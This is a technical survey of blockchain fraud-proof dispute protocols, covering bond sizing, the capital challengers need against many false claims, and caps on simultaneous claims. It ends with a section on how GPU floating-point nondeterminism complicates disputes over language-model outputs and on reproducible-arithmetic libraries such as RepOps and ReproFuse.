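Dave also avoids the multi-stage search by using long steps, recording a state after each, and requiring a cryptographic proof of only the disputed step.

For 65,536 claims in groups of eight, Nehab and colleagues calculate a worst case of about 25 days, or 40 if the attacker uses its full week of blocking. They tuned the spare time to that number of claims, which nobody would know beforehand. With the fixed settings they recommend, groups of four with eight hours of spare time, the same attack takes 33 days, or 48 with blocking.

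All four figures assume that they have found the attacker's best delaying strategy. An exhaustive computer search with up to 4,096 claims supports this, but they have not proved it. What they have proved is that a dispute takes fewer than

13*K* + log<sub>*G*</sub> *N* + 2√(*K* log<sub>*G*</sub> *N*)

rounds, where *K* is the number of losses allowed, *G* the group size and *N* the number of claims. For *K* = 21, *G* = 4 and *N* = 65,536, that is about 307 rounds, or 230 days. The real worst case is probably much closer to 33 days, but the guarantee is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

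To contest a million false claims, which would cost the attacker 3 million ETH, the honest side needs a bond of 3 ETH and about 7 ETH for fees.

The low bond also makes it cheap to cause small delays. This is the main objection in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, a reply to Dave by Shoup, one of BoLD's designers. A single false claim keeps the game going for 21 rounds. Shoup assumes ten hours per round, as in a faster variant that Nehab and colleagues propose but have not fully analyzed, and gets a delay of 1.75 days beyond the normal week. With the recommended 18-hour rounds, the delay would be almost nine days. Shoup estimates that if everyone wanted to withdraw at once, even a 1.75-day delay would cost Arbitrum's users about 200 ETH in lost interest, while the attacker would lose 3 ETH. Shoup later put the cost for an ordinary week at only 1.4 ETH, or 24 ETH if the attacker timed the attack to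 coincide with a 100,000 ETH withdrawal. A 3 ETH bond thus looks adequate on most days, but not during a mass withdrawal.

### What the honest side must spend

Nehab and colleagues state that under BoLD the honest side must be able to invest at least 13.4 percent of what the attacker is willing to lose, compared with 51 percent under Optimism's game. They draw partly on the work of Luca Donno, a researcher at L2BEAT, who argues in *Fraud proofs war* (2024) that one honest challenger may not be enough, because an attacker can win if the defenders run out of money first.

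The 13.4 percent figure for BoLD is slightly too low. Arbitrum calculates that, assuming very high Ethereum fees, defenders need $1 for every $6.46 that attackers spend, or 15.5 percent of the attackers' spending. The 13.4 percent figure is the defenders' share of what both sides spend together, 1 ÷ (1 + 6.46). Nehab and colleagues use the right ratio elsewhere in their paper, where they put the cost of resisting a 3-million-ETH attack at about 465,000 ETH.

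The same slip would matter much more for Optimism. Defenders need about half as much as the attacker if 51 percent refers to the attacker's spending, but slightly more than the attacker if it refers to the combined total. Optimism's formula supports the second reading, since each reply requires a bond 9.5 percent larger than the bond on the move it answers. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a later post by Dave's designers, also supports it, putting the honest side's expenses at a million ETH against a million-ETH attack.

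Arbitrum's bridge held about $3.4 billion in October 2024. If an attacker were willing to lose that much to steal the funds, defenders would still have to raise about $530 million under BoLD's ratio.

Shoup objects that the comparison is unfair because Dave relies on a cryptographic proof for the disputed step and the deployed version of BoLD does not. With such proofs, BoLD would need only one level. Let *T* be the attacker's budget, *B* the bond and *P* the cost of answering one false claim. The attacker can afford *T*/*B* claims, so the honest side pays at most (*T*/*B*)*P* + *B*. The minimum is 2√(*TP*), reached when *B* = √(*TP*), so the honest side's costs would grow with the square root of the attacker's budget. Shoup estimates *P* at 1.3 ETH, which means a 3-million-ETH attack would cost the honest side about 4,000 ETH. Nehab and colleagues arrive at the same total for single-level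 BoLD. However, the bond would have to be about 2,000 ETH.

The table applies these estimates to an attacker who loses a million ETH.

| Protocol | Money the honest side needs | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| PRT, single-stage | about 2 ETH | 20 weeks |
| Dave, groups of four | about 10 ETH | about 5 weeks |
| BoLD, single-level (not deployed) | about 2,300 ETH | 1 to 2 weeks |
| BoLD, as deployed | about 155,000 ETH | 1 to 2 weeks |
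| Optimism | over 1,000,000 ETH | 1 week, or up to 17 days with every clock extension |

These sums leave out the cost of getting a move onto Ethereum while an attacker pays to keep it off. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that a defender in a BoLD dispute should have at least $12 million for this if the attacker stands to gain $10 billion. That would far exceed Dave's 10 ETH, although the estimate is for BoLD and Dave's moves follow a different schedule.

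### The record on live networks

Optimism's dispute game went live in June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). BoLD went live on two Arbitrum networks in February 2025, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025). Optimism upgraded its contracts on September 24, 2026, and L2BEAT reports that anyone may still propose and challenge and that the opening bond is still 0.08 ETH. The published results for PRT and Dave are the laboratory test and the calculations above.

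Base, a rollup that Coinbase incubated, gave up its interactive game in 2026. Base cites the seven-day wait for withdrawals and the risk that an incorrect state could become final if challengers can't fund every dispute. In the new system, a sealed processor attests to each state, and anyone can overturn a false one with a single cryptographic proof. The system was running by May 21, 2026, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. Coutinho and Teixeira (2025), in *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, name four other projects that have adopted single-proof disputes.

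Shoup calculates that a rollup could combine the two methods by playing the interactive game against a few false claims and proving the whole computation once there are about ten. The honest side would never need more than 1.8 ETH, however many false claims the attacker posted. This combination works because proofs for rollups have become cheap. It would not yet work for a large AI model if proving the model's computation costs as much as Arun and colleagues estimate.

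Evidence from real disputes is scarce. Before the 2024 launch, an Optimism developer reported in *Protocol Upgrade #7* that every game on the test network had ended correctly. The worked example in Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* also comes from a test network. Neither shows how a defender would fare against an attacker with hundreds of millions of dollars to lose.

The documented failures are software faults. Hacken's *Real-World OP Fault-Proof Vulnerabilities & Fixes* describes five bugs that auditors and researchers found in Optimism's system in 2024 and early 2025, including one in the clock used to determine who has run out of time. Developers fixed all five before anyone exploited them. In April 2026, Optimism told everyone who runs its challenger program to install another set of security fixes. A smaller rollup, Phala, switched from cryptographic proofs to a dispute game in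 January 2026 and switched back 13 days later. L2BEAT found that the game could not have worked, because the program that runs disputes had no entry for Phala's chain and would have crashed.

Optimism's foundation and an elected security council can also act together to replace the contracts without notice and recover bonds that a bug has sent to the wrong party. A thief would face this human intervention as well as the challenge game, so the absence of a successful theft is weak evidence that the bonds alone would have prevented one.

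## Why does contesting every claim at once take capital in proportion to their number?

The protocols for Ethereum help an honest party defend one true answer against many false ones. Someone who watches many unrelated claims has a different problem, because if a thousand false claims about different payments are open on the same day, disproving one does nothing about the rest. Lerner and Futoransky acknowledge in *BATTLE for Bitcoin* that unless something limits how many tournaments run at once, a challenger who wants to contest every active claim needs capital that grows linearly with the number of tournaments. They don't derive this result, but the derivation is short.

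### The basic sum

Call a claim live if it is neither final nor rejected. Let *M* be the number of live claims, *b* the bond for each challenge, and *f* the challenger's other costs in each dispute, mainly transaction fees. A challenger who has to open every dispute before any of them pays out needs

*M*(*b* + *f*).

Suppose the bond is $280 and the fee is $40, Lerner and Futoransky's estimate for publishing a short proof. Each dispute then takes $320, so a thousand disputes take $320,000 and two thousand take $640,000.

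The capital needed adds up only across disputes that are open at the same time. A challenger who opens ten disputes a day, each lasting five days, has about 50 open at any moment and needs $16,000. Over a year, the same $16,000 would cover 3,650 disputes.

Longer challenge windows leave more claims open to challenge at once. Teixeira's *Best of Both Worlds?* gives the example of a rollup that posts a result every 12 hours and allows seven days for challenges, so at least 14 results are open at any time.

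### Only the asserter can afford to wait

A challenger facing a thousand asserters cannot fund later disputes with winnings from earlier ones the way an honest asserter can in BATTLE, because the rules on delay are different for the two sides.

The asserter loses nothing by leaving its 500th dispute until the scheduled round. The schedule also adds rounds as the number of potential challengers grows, so the asserter gets more time when it has more work. But if a challenger leaves the 500th claim for later, that claim becomes final. With one-day timelock periods, the challenger has one day to register, while a hostile asserter can make each dispute last five days. The first reward may therefore arrive several days too late to fund another challenge.

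Lerner and Futoransky explain why rescheduling disputes would not solve this on Bitcoin. The participants sign the order of disputes in advance, when they know who the potential challengers are but not when each claim will arrive. They can spread the challengers over several rounds, but no fixed schedule can guarantee that a challenger's money will last if claims can arrive at any time and share a dispute window.

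They argue that protecting mainly the asserters, who are likely to be a few specialized firms, can be enough for a bridge. That argument is weaker for a system in which anyone can make claims, since a stranger can make as many claims as the bonds allow.

The asserter's single starting bond also protects only one claim. An asserter with a thousand true claims, all challenged at once, would need a starting bond for each of the thousand tournaments.

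### How often the same money can be used

A challenger could recycle its winnings if the deadlines left enough time. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* has no formula for this case, but its doubling schedule can be applied to the challenger. Suppose *n* rounds of disputes fit before the last deadline and each win doubles the money. A challenger that starts with *k* bonds can open *k* disputes in the first round, 2*k* in the second and 4*k* in the third, for a total of

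*k*(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1).

| Rounds before the deadline | Disputes per starting bond | Starting bonds needed for 1,023 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 |
| 3 | 7 | 147 |
| 5 | 31 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 |

A challenger who contests all 1,023 claims in one round needs a bond for each, but one bond is enough if the challenges are spread over ten rounds. If each dispute takes five days, the tenth round starts on day 45. The challenge window would have to stay open at least that long, and every honest asserter would have to wait for it to close before an uncontested claim became final.

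The windows in use are much shorter relative to the disputes. Under Arbitrum's rules, a dispute can last as long as the seven-day window. A challenger who commits money on the first day may not get it back until the window has closed. If all the claims open together, that leaves time for only one full round.

The doubling formula also assumes that disputes cost nothing and that the winner receives the loser's whole bond. If the winner's reward is *w*, each dispute starts with *b* + *f* and ends with *b* + *w*. The money therefore grows by a factor of

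*q* = (*b* + *w*) / (*b* + *f*)

in each round, and *k* starting stakes of *b* + *f* cover about

*k*(*q*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) / (*q* − 1)

disputes, or *kn* if *q* is exactly 1. With a $280 bond, a $40 fee and a $280 reward, *q* is 1.75. Ten rounds then cover about 358 disputes per stake, and three stakes, or $960, are just enough for 1,023 claims.

Recycling stakes helps much less when rewards are smaller. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) reports that most rollups pay nearly all of the loser's deposit to the challenger, while Arbitrum's documentation guarantees only 1 percent. At 1 percent, ignoring fees, ten rounds cover only 10.5 disputes per stake, so 1,023 claims would need 98 stakes. If the winner received no reward and paid its own $40 fee, its money would shrink each round, and ten rounds would cover about six disputes per stake.

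### Rival answers and separate questions

Knockout brackets work only when the claims conflict. Two different answers to one question cannot both be right, so a match between them always removes at least one false answer, even if the honest party takes no part in it. Claims about different questions are independent. A host's statements about its answers to two unrelated prompts might both be true or both be false, so a match between them would decide nothing, and each false statement needs its own dispute.

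Nehab and colleagues estimate that 10 ETH is enough under Dave to defeat a million false answers to the same question. Defeating false answers to many different questions takes much more capital, because each question becomes a separate dispute between two claims. If an attacker gives one false answer to each of a thousand questions, the honest side needs a 3 ETH bond for each dispute and, by Shoup's estimate, about 1 ETH in fees. That comes to about 4,000 ETH, while the attacker's bonds total only 3,000 ETH.

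Some claims each build on the one before, so they are neither rivals nor fully independent. Arbitrum's validators post a new claim about the state of the chain roughly every hour, so around 168 are open during a seven-day window. An honest proposer still needs only one 3,600 ETH bond, which moves to its latest claim and backs all the earlier ones. A single bond could not cover unrelated claims in this way, because they do not build on one another.

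Teixeira found that the honest side's work grows in proportion to the attacker's resources in a newer kind of rollup dispute, where a challenger refutes each false claim with a separate cryptographic proof. That growth has a ceiling. In the example, each 12-hour computation has 3,600 slices, and once someone has proved them all, the correct result is known and every rival result fails, however many there are. Independent claims have no such ceiling, because each new claim adds a new computation.

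A shortage of resources also does less harm in Teixeira's example than in a challenge game over independent claims. If the only honest validator has a hundredth of the computing power it needs, the rollup slows to a hundredth of its normal speed, but no false result becomes final. In the challenge game, false claims that nobody can afford to dispute are accepted.

### Money locked and money lost

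A thousand disputes require $320,000, of which $280,000 is for bonds and $40,000 is for fees. A challenger who wins every dispute gets the bonds back, but recovers the fees only if the rewards are large enough.

While the bonds are locked, the challenger loses the income the money could have earned elsewhere. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* calculates this cost by multiplying the bond by a yearly rate of return and by the fraction of a year it is locked. Locking 3,600 ETH for a year at 3 percent costs 108 ETH. By the same method, locking $280,000 at 5 percent costs $14,000 for a year, or about $270 for a single seven-day dispute.

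With on-demand bonds, the reserve can earn interest until a dispute opens, but it must be available within the challenge window, which in BATTLE may be only a day.

An honest challenger may therefore run out of cash before it can open every dispute. Alvarez and colleagues call exploiting this a resource exhaustion attack and point out that it can succeed even if the protocol would have repaid the honest parties in full afterwards. A challenger with $32,000 can open only 100 of the thousand disputes, even if it is certain to win them all.

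Borrowing could cover the shortfall. A lender with the relevant data could run the verification predicate to check that the claims were false before lending. But the lender would have to do this before the window closed, and would still risk losing the money to a missed deadline or a software fault.

For the same reason, Teixeira defines "one honest validator" as a unit of honest resources, such as capital and computing power, rather than as a person. When claims are independent, the number of units needed rises with the number of false claims.

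### Does anyone have to contest everything?

An honest challenger needs to post bonds only against the claims that fail the predicate. If ten out of a thousand claims are false, it needs $3,200 for disputes instead of the $320,000 needed to contest them all. It must still check all thousand claims, which costs $10,000 at $10 per check, even if every claim is true.

This saving is reliable only when false claims are rare. An attacker decides how many false claims to post and can post them all on the same day, so a challenger who prepares for ten may face a thousand. The saving also disappears if the asserter reveals its evidence only after a challenge, since the challenger then has to risk a bond to find out whether the claim is true.

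Challengers can also divide the disputes among themselves. Ten challengers with $32,000 each can together fund all thousand disputes, so the total is the same but no single party has to raise it. They do have to coordinate so that they don't contest the same claims. If each picked 100 false claims at random, all ten would miss any given claim with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent, so roughly 349 false claims would become final.

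Challengers can't fully avoid duplicate disputes by checking the blockchain for claims that already have a challenger, because that challenger may be the claimant's accomplice and intend to lose. If all ten challengers guarded against this by disputing all thousand claims, they would open 10,000 disputes and need $3.2 million. A pool avoids the duplication by acting as one challenger, but its members must agree on what to dispute and raise the money in time.

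Rewards create another obstacle to sharing. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, study what happens when several challengers find the same false claim and only one gets paid. Suppose each challenger spends $10 finding the error, the winner spends another $40 on the dispute, and the reward is $280. If the system picks the winner at random, challengers break even on average when there are 24 of them and lose money when there are 25. If challengers can bid to go first, competition can use up the whole reward, however large, and leave nobody paid for finding the error.

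Paying every successful challenger can work if the asserter's deposit is large enough to cover all the challengers' costs. For one version of this rule, Lee and colleagues set the minimum deposit at *cA*/(1 − *η*), where *c* is the highest cost any challenger faces, *A* is the number of challengers colluding with the asserter, and *η* is the share of the deposit that the colluders must lose. The formula applies only when colluders make up more than 1 − *η* of all *N* challengers. In that case, the minimum is always greater than *cN*, so it grows with the number of challengers. This contradicts their description of the rule as "scale-free", meaning that the deposit need not grow with that number.

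Obscure claims may attract no challengers. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), a proposal for paying people affected by AI agents' actions, requires every class of claim to have at least one watcher with a financial motive. It concedes that low-value and niche claims will remain exposed until there is a market for paid watchers.

The attacker also has to risk a bond on every false claim, but this may not deter a mass attack, because the attacker loses only the bonds on claims that someone contests. Suppose it posts a thousand false claims with a $280 bond on each, and every claim that gets through is worth $1,000. If challengers can afford only 100 disputes, the attacker loses $28,000 in bonds, gets the rest of its bonds back, and gains $900,000 from the uncontested claims.

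On-demand bonds could make the attack even cheaper. Because a FLEX asserter posts its bond only after the challenger does, an attacker could make many false claims and abandon any that were challenged without posting a bond. The challenger would stop the false claim but receive no reward to put toward further challenges. A persistent bond, posted in advance, could punish this behavior, but Lerner and Futoransky treat such bonds as optional.

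When one deposit backs the whole claim, the attacker can also enter its own challenger. Lee calculates that if this challenger wins, the attacker loses only the part of the deposit that the system does not pay out as a reward. If the reward is 90 percent of a $280 deposit, the attacker loses $28. The false claim still fails, but an honest challenger who also disputed it has paid its costs and gets no reward.

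Requiring higher bonds from asserters would improve the ratio between the two sides' spending. Shoup describes a rule for rival claims under which the first claim needs a bond of *P*, the second 2*P*, the third 3*P*, and so on, where *P* is the cost of answering one claim. An attacker with *N* false claims then has to post about *N*<sup>2</sup>*P*/2, while the honest side needs at most about 2*NP*. With a thousand claims and a *P* of $40, the attacker posts about $20 million and the honest side needs at most about $80,000. The honest side's capital still grows in proportion to the number of claims, but only with the square root of the attacker's budget. If the same rule were applied to independent claims, honest asserters would also have to post larger bonds whenever many honest claims were open at once.

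## How does a cap on simultaneous claims work, and what does it cost?

A concurrency cap limits how many claims may be live at the same time. If the limit is *m*, a challenger with enough money for *m* disputes can contest every live claim, however many arrive over a year. At $320 per dispute (a $280 bond and a $40 fee), a challenger needs $6,400 under a cap of 20. Lerner and Futoransky conclude that a cap gives challengers a guarantee comparable to the one BATTLE gives an honest asserter, because the capital challengers need stays constant.

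A claim stays live until its dispute ends, so the challenger gets its stake back before a new claim can take the slot, and can use the same money again. But rewards also have to cover the fees. If the challenger earns $3 from a dispute that costs it $40, it loses $37 on each win. It would lose $37,000 over a thousand such disputes in succession, even if no more than 20 were ever open at once.

### Why the limit has to apply to claims

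Limiting disputes but not claims would make matters worse. Suppose 1,000 claims are live and the rules allow 20 disputes at a time. If no dispute ends before the challenge windows close, the other 980 claims become final unchecked. An attacker could cause this by having accomplices fill all 20 places with baseless challenges to true claims.

The system therefore has to turn away or delay the 21st claim itself. It could also accept the claim but pause the time limit for disputing it until a place is free. This has the same effect, because the claim can't become final before someone has had a chance to dispute it.

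The limit must not apply to objections. Arbitrum requires a minimum interval between claims, by default 75 Ethereum blocks, or about 15 minutes. According to Arbitrum's *Configure assertion control*, this interval does not apply when a validator detects an incorrect claim, so the challenge can begin at once.

### Keeping count

On Ethereum, a smart contract can enforce a cap with a single stored number. The contract adds one when it accepts a claim, subtracts one when a claim becomes final or fails, and rejects new claims while the number equals *m*.

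Taiko, an Ethereum rollup, limits how many batches of transactions can be unverified at once. L2BEAT's *Sequencing* lists a maximum of 324,000, after which Taiko's contract rejects new batches. Taiko relies on cryptographic proofs instead of challenges, and a limit this high would hardly help a challenger anyway. The limit appears to protect the contract's storage, which has room for 360,000 batches.

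Arbitrum limits the number of live claims indirectly, through a minimum interval between claims. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD: A technical deep dive*, anyone can confirm an unchallenged claim after 6.4 days. At one claim every 15 minutes, about 614 claims could be live at once. If disputes kept claims live twice as long, that number would double, an increase that a contract could prevent by counting live claims.

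A strict cap on the number of open claims can block new claims if old ones never clear. OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Audit*, which examined a later version of Taiko's contracts in late 2025, describes a bookkeeping error that would have stopped finalization permanently. Unfinished proposals would have accumulated until the storage was full, and the contract would then have rejected every new one. Taiko's developers fixed the error. OpenZeppelin also found that an attacker could fill the storage while a conflict between proofs was holding up finalization. The attack would cost little more than transaction fees, because the contract refunded the other charges.

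A Bitcoin script can't keep such a count. It can check conditions on the transaction that spends its own output, but it has no access to the number of other open tournaments. However, Bitcoin doesn't let anyone spend the same output twice, and two other bridge designs use this rule to limit claims.

Alpen Labs' *Introducing the Strata bridge* (2024) describes a "stake chain", which lets an operator use one stake for a series of claims but never for two at once. To process several claims in parallel, an operator must open more chains and lock up more money. *Clementine*, by Bal, Aumayr and colleagues, divides each operator's work into rounds with a fixed number of claims. If the operator moves its collateral to the next round before every claim in the current one is final, a challenger can take that collateral away.

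These limits apply to each operator separately, so 20 operators with ten claims each could have 200 live claims. The limits are meant to ensure that every claim has collateral behind it. Clementine also reduces the number of disputes a challenger has to fight, because one successful challenge removes the operator's collateral, and without it the operator can't collect on its other claims. The capital a challenger needs therefore grows with the number of dishonest operators rather than the number of false claims. This depends on a fixed group of known operators, because in an open system an attacker could make each false claim under a new name.

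### The Tournament Chain

Lerner and Futoransky use a Tournament Chain instead of a counter. It is a series of pre-signed transactions in which each link opens a slot for one tournament. Publishing the next link requires spending an output of the previous one, which a relative timelock prevents until *t* timelock periods have passed. Any participant may then publish it. The participants can also open a slot sooner if they all agree.

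Each link has an output that an operator spends to start Phase 1 of a tournament. If two operators try to spend it at once, the first confirmed transaction starts the tournament and the other fails without penalty. Lerner and Futoransky considered penalizing anyone who opened a conflicting tournament while another was active. They rejected the idea because two honest operators might act at the same time without knowing about each other.

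The timelock measures only the time since the last slot opened, not whether its tournament has finished. Waiting for the tournament to finish would be hard to arrange with pre-signed transactions. *Union* (2025), a paper on Rootstock's bridge, explains that changing any input or output of a transaction invalidates the signatures on every later transaction that depends on it. A tournament can end in many transactions, depending on who wins. The signers would probably need a separate continuation of the chain for each ending, and the number of continuations would multiply with every link.

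The chain also protects challengers only if it covers all the claims they watch. Lerner and Futoransky introduce it to prevent simultaneous tournaments over the same deposit. If each of 1,000 deposits had its own chain, 1,000 tournaments could still be open at once.

Operators who find one slot at a time too slow can shorten the wait, put several starting outputs on each link, or run several chains in parallel. Let *D* be the longest time a tournament can last, *s* the number of slots per link, and *K* the number of chains. The number of live tournaments can then reach

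*K* × *s* × ⌈*D*/*t*⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Whichever method the operators choose, doubling the rate at which tournaments open roughly doubles the capital a challenger needs.

### How long must the wait be?

For *N* parties, Lerner and Futoransky suggest

*t* = 2 + 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *N*⌉

and state that this prevents overlap. With 1,000 parties, *t* is 22. They define *t* in timelock periods, so with one-day periods a new tournament could open every 22 days. By their own figures, however, Phase 1 alone can take 60 periods, and the two phases together can take 112. Up to six tournaments could then be live at once, three of them in Phase 2, when challengers have to post bonds.

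The formula works much better if *t* counts whole rounds, with two for registration and ten for each phase. Lerner and Futoransky do not state this reading, which is an inference from their other figures. A round lasts five periods, or six in Phase 1, so 22 rounds take between 110 and 132 days. Each chain could therefore open only about three tournaments a year, or five on their suggested smaller bridge, where a tournament takes up to 72 days.

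A shorter wait might still protect challengers, since they need bonds only in Phase 2. With 1,000 parties, Phase 1 always takes 60 days and Phase 2 takes at most 52. If tournaments opened 52 days apart, their second phases wouldn't overlap even though the tournaments would, provided the winner of Phase 1 couldn't postpone the start of Phase 2. A challenger could then reuse one stake for seven tournaments a year.

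Even seven a year is very few, because every reimbursement claim needs a slot, even if no one contests it. If the smaller bridge handled 1,000 claims a year, it would need about 200 parallel chains. A challenger ready to contest claims on all of them would need about 200 stakes, or $64,000. The participants could open slots early, but only if every member signed.

### Opening a slot and abandoning it

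An operator can also open a slot and then make no claim, which Lerner and Futoransky call the open-and-abandon attack. If nobody else registers a claim before the registration window closes, the slot is wasted. All the transactions signed for its tournament are wasted too, because their signatures refer to the link that opened the slot, and the participants have to sign a new set.

The attacker pays only a transaction fee. If slots open 112 days apart, four well-timed openings could use up a chain for more than a year. Timing matters because another operator with a claim ready could take a slot first.

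Lerner and Futoransky propose putting the opener's identifier in the opening transaction. If the opener makes no claim, the blockchain on the other side of the bridge slashes the opener's persistent bond. The participants then remove the opener from the group and move the affected funds to a new chain. Meanwhile, the bridge needs spare links to keep working, and each link needs its own set of signed matches. With 1,000 asserters and ten spare links, the participants would have to prepare about 5 million pairings.

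The proposed rule penalizes only openers who register nothing. An attacker might avoid the penalty by registering a false claim and abandoning it when someone objects, so the bridge would also have to slash persistent bonds for abandoned claims.

In another proposal, the wait depends on how many participants sign the next link. If the longest wait is *T* and *i* participants sign, the link can open after *T*/*i*. If a group of 20 sets *T* at 120 days, an attacker acting alone can open a slot only every 120 days, while all 20 members together can open one every six days.

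This slows a lone attacker, but it weakens the cap. If a slot opens every six days and a tournament can last 72 days, up to 12 tournaments could be live at once. Honest members could keep the count that Bitcoin can't and refuse to sign while too many were live. But they couldn't stop an attacker who controlled 10 of the 20 identities from opening a slot every 12 days and keeping six tournaments live.

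Lerner and Futoransky also consider requiring an on-demand bond from whoever opens a tournament. The attacker would then lose money on each abandoned slot, but the rule is hard to implement on Bitcoin. A normal signature commits to the exact output that a transaction spends, including the identifier of the transaction that created it. Nobody knows at setup who will open a slot or which transaction will fund the bond, so the participants would need to sign a separate set of matches for each possible opener. With 1,000 asserters, that is about 500 million pairings per slot.

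ANYPREVOUT, a proposed change to Bitcoin, would remove this obstacle by allowing signatures that do not commit to a particular input. *BIP 118 signing from scratch + on-chain rebinding proof* (2026) demonstrates such a signature on Inquisition, an experimental version of Bitcoin's software. The signature remained valid with a different input but failed when the destination or amount changed. Bitcoin's main network would need a rule change to accept these signatures. Lerner and Futoransky leave both the opening bond and better ways of limiting tournaments as open problems.

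### Capital against throughput

Any cap limits throughput, even if a contract can enforce it perfectly. If at most *m* claims may be live and each stays live for *L* days, the system can handle no more than

*m*/*L* claims per day.

The table shows the yearly maximum under a cap of 100, for which a challenger needs $32,000.

| Time each claim stays live | Most claims per year |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 36,500 |
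| 7 days | about 5,200 |
| 31 days | about 1,180 |
| 72 days | about 510 |
| 112 days | about 330 |

To handle ten times as many claims, the system must either raise the cap tenfold, so that challengers need $320,000, or settle claims ten times as fast. Faster settlement requires no extra capital, but it leaves challengers less time to check a claim and get an objection through.

Whoever sets the cap also has to estimate how much money honest challengers can raise. If challengers can fund only 50 disputes and the cap is 100, an attacker who fills every slot with false claims will get 50 of them accepted.

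An attacker can reduce throughput further by keeping claims live longer. If a dispute doubled the wait, as it can on Arbitrum, challenging every claim would halve throughput, but the attacker would lose a bond on each true claim.

Filling the slots with true claims could be much cheaper, because the attacker would get all its bonds back. At an interest rate of 5 percent, locking up $28,000 in bonds on 100 true claims for a week costs about $27, and nobody else can make a claim during that week. On a bridge, the attacker would first have to make 100 real payments to users. In a system where true claims cost almost nothing to produce, the operator would need to charge a nonrefundable fee for each claim, which honest asserters would also have to pay.

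## How can a challenger show that a model's output was computed wrongly?

Refereed delegation works only if honest parties get identical results. Rollups ensure this with simulated processors, on which every instruction has one correct result. But two honest hosts can run the same language model on the same prompt and get different text, so an honest host could lose its bond if the check only compared the texts.

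### Why honest machines disagree

Most models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Because of the rounding, the order of a sum can change its result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the exact value in parentheses is −65,503. The format can't store that number because neighboring values of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the added 1 is lost.

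Running a model means adding up thousands of products, and GPUs do this in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip. Badash and colleagues worked out the order by feeding chips specially chosen numbers. Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to the running total and then another eight, while the newer H100 adds all 16 at once. Software adds more variation. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search for the fastest settings on three types of GPU, and all three got the same settings for only three of nine matrix sizes.

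These differences are tiny, but they can change the words a language model writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by scoring every possible next token. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after that point may differ. If the chance of a switch is 0.2 percent at each token, the chance of at least one switch over 1,000 tokens is 86 percent.

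Cooper and colleagues measured the effect with three small open models and four sets of test questions, always taking the top-scoring token to rule out random sampling. Answers differed between at least two of the three GPU types on 31 to 100 percent of the problems, depending on the model and the question set. Even on a single GPU, up to a quarter of repeated answers differed because the server had processed the request alongside different numbers of other requests.

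A challenger with another type of GPU would therefore wrongly flag an honest host most of the time. A dishonest host could also blame its hardware for any mismatch.

### Making the arithmetic identical

opML, an early system that Conway, So and colleagues presented in 2024, runs the model as a program for a simulated processor, much as a rollup does. It divides the program into small units and translates only the disputed unit into processor instructions. Allen and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Every write to memory requires updating a tree of hashes, and the simulated processor can't work in parallel, which limits it on large matrix multiplications.

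Verde still uses the GPU, but its software library, RepOps, fixes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute many entries at once without affecting the results, as long as it adds the products within each entry in a set order. Arun and colleagues report that this makes results bit-for-bit identical on different GPUs.

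The parties can then search for the first difference between their results, as in any refereed computation. They first find the step where it occurs. For generated text, a natural step is producing one token. Within that step, they compare hashes for each operator (a single operation on blocks of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication). Each hash covers the operator's type, inputs and outputs.

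The referee can often settle a dispute without doing any arithmetic. If the host used a model with a different structure, the referee can compare the disputed operator with the published design. If the host used the right structure with different weights, their hash won't match the published one, and only the honest party can produce a short proof that it has the right weights. The referee reruns the operator only if the parties agree on its inputs but disagree on its output. Arun and colleagues estimate that rerunning it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

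RepOps slows the host down on every request, including undisputed ones. Arun and colleagues measured the slowdown against ordinary software at the same precision.

| Model and task | T4 GPU | A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), inference | 74% | 84% |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama 1B, inference | 218% | 58% |
| Llama 1B, training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama 8B, inference | not tested | 98% |
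| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | not tested | 126% |

These whole-model figures are a better guide than those for single matrix multiplications, which Arun and colleagues put at under 30 percent in one place and as high as 70 percent in another. But a commercial host's overhead may be higher than even the whole-model figures, because RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers, while the models Cooper and colleagues tested use a 16-bit format by default. RepOps also guarantees matching results only when each party runs the model on one GPU, which rules out the largest open models.

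ReproFuse, more recent software by Cooper and colleagues, is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for reducing differences between GPUs. It stores the weights in 16 bits and expands them to 32 bits only inside the chip, where it adds everything in a fixed order. Answers from the three GPU types matched in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth they differed on one problem. But ReproFuse can't use the H100's fastest circuits, and most layers ran faster on the cheaper L40S.

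Matching text is not enough for a dispute game, though. ReproFuse fixes the order in the linear layers, which do most of the computation, but not in the attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones. When Cooper and colleagues compared the H100 with the other GPUs, the gap between the two top scores was bit-for-bit identical at fewer than 10 percent of positions. A search that compared hashes would probably stop at the first attention step, where honest runs also differ, and never reach the host's fraud.

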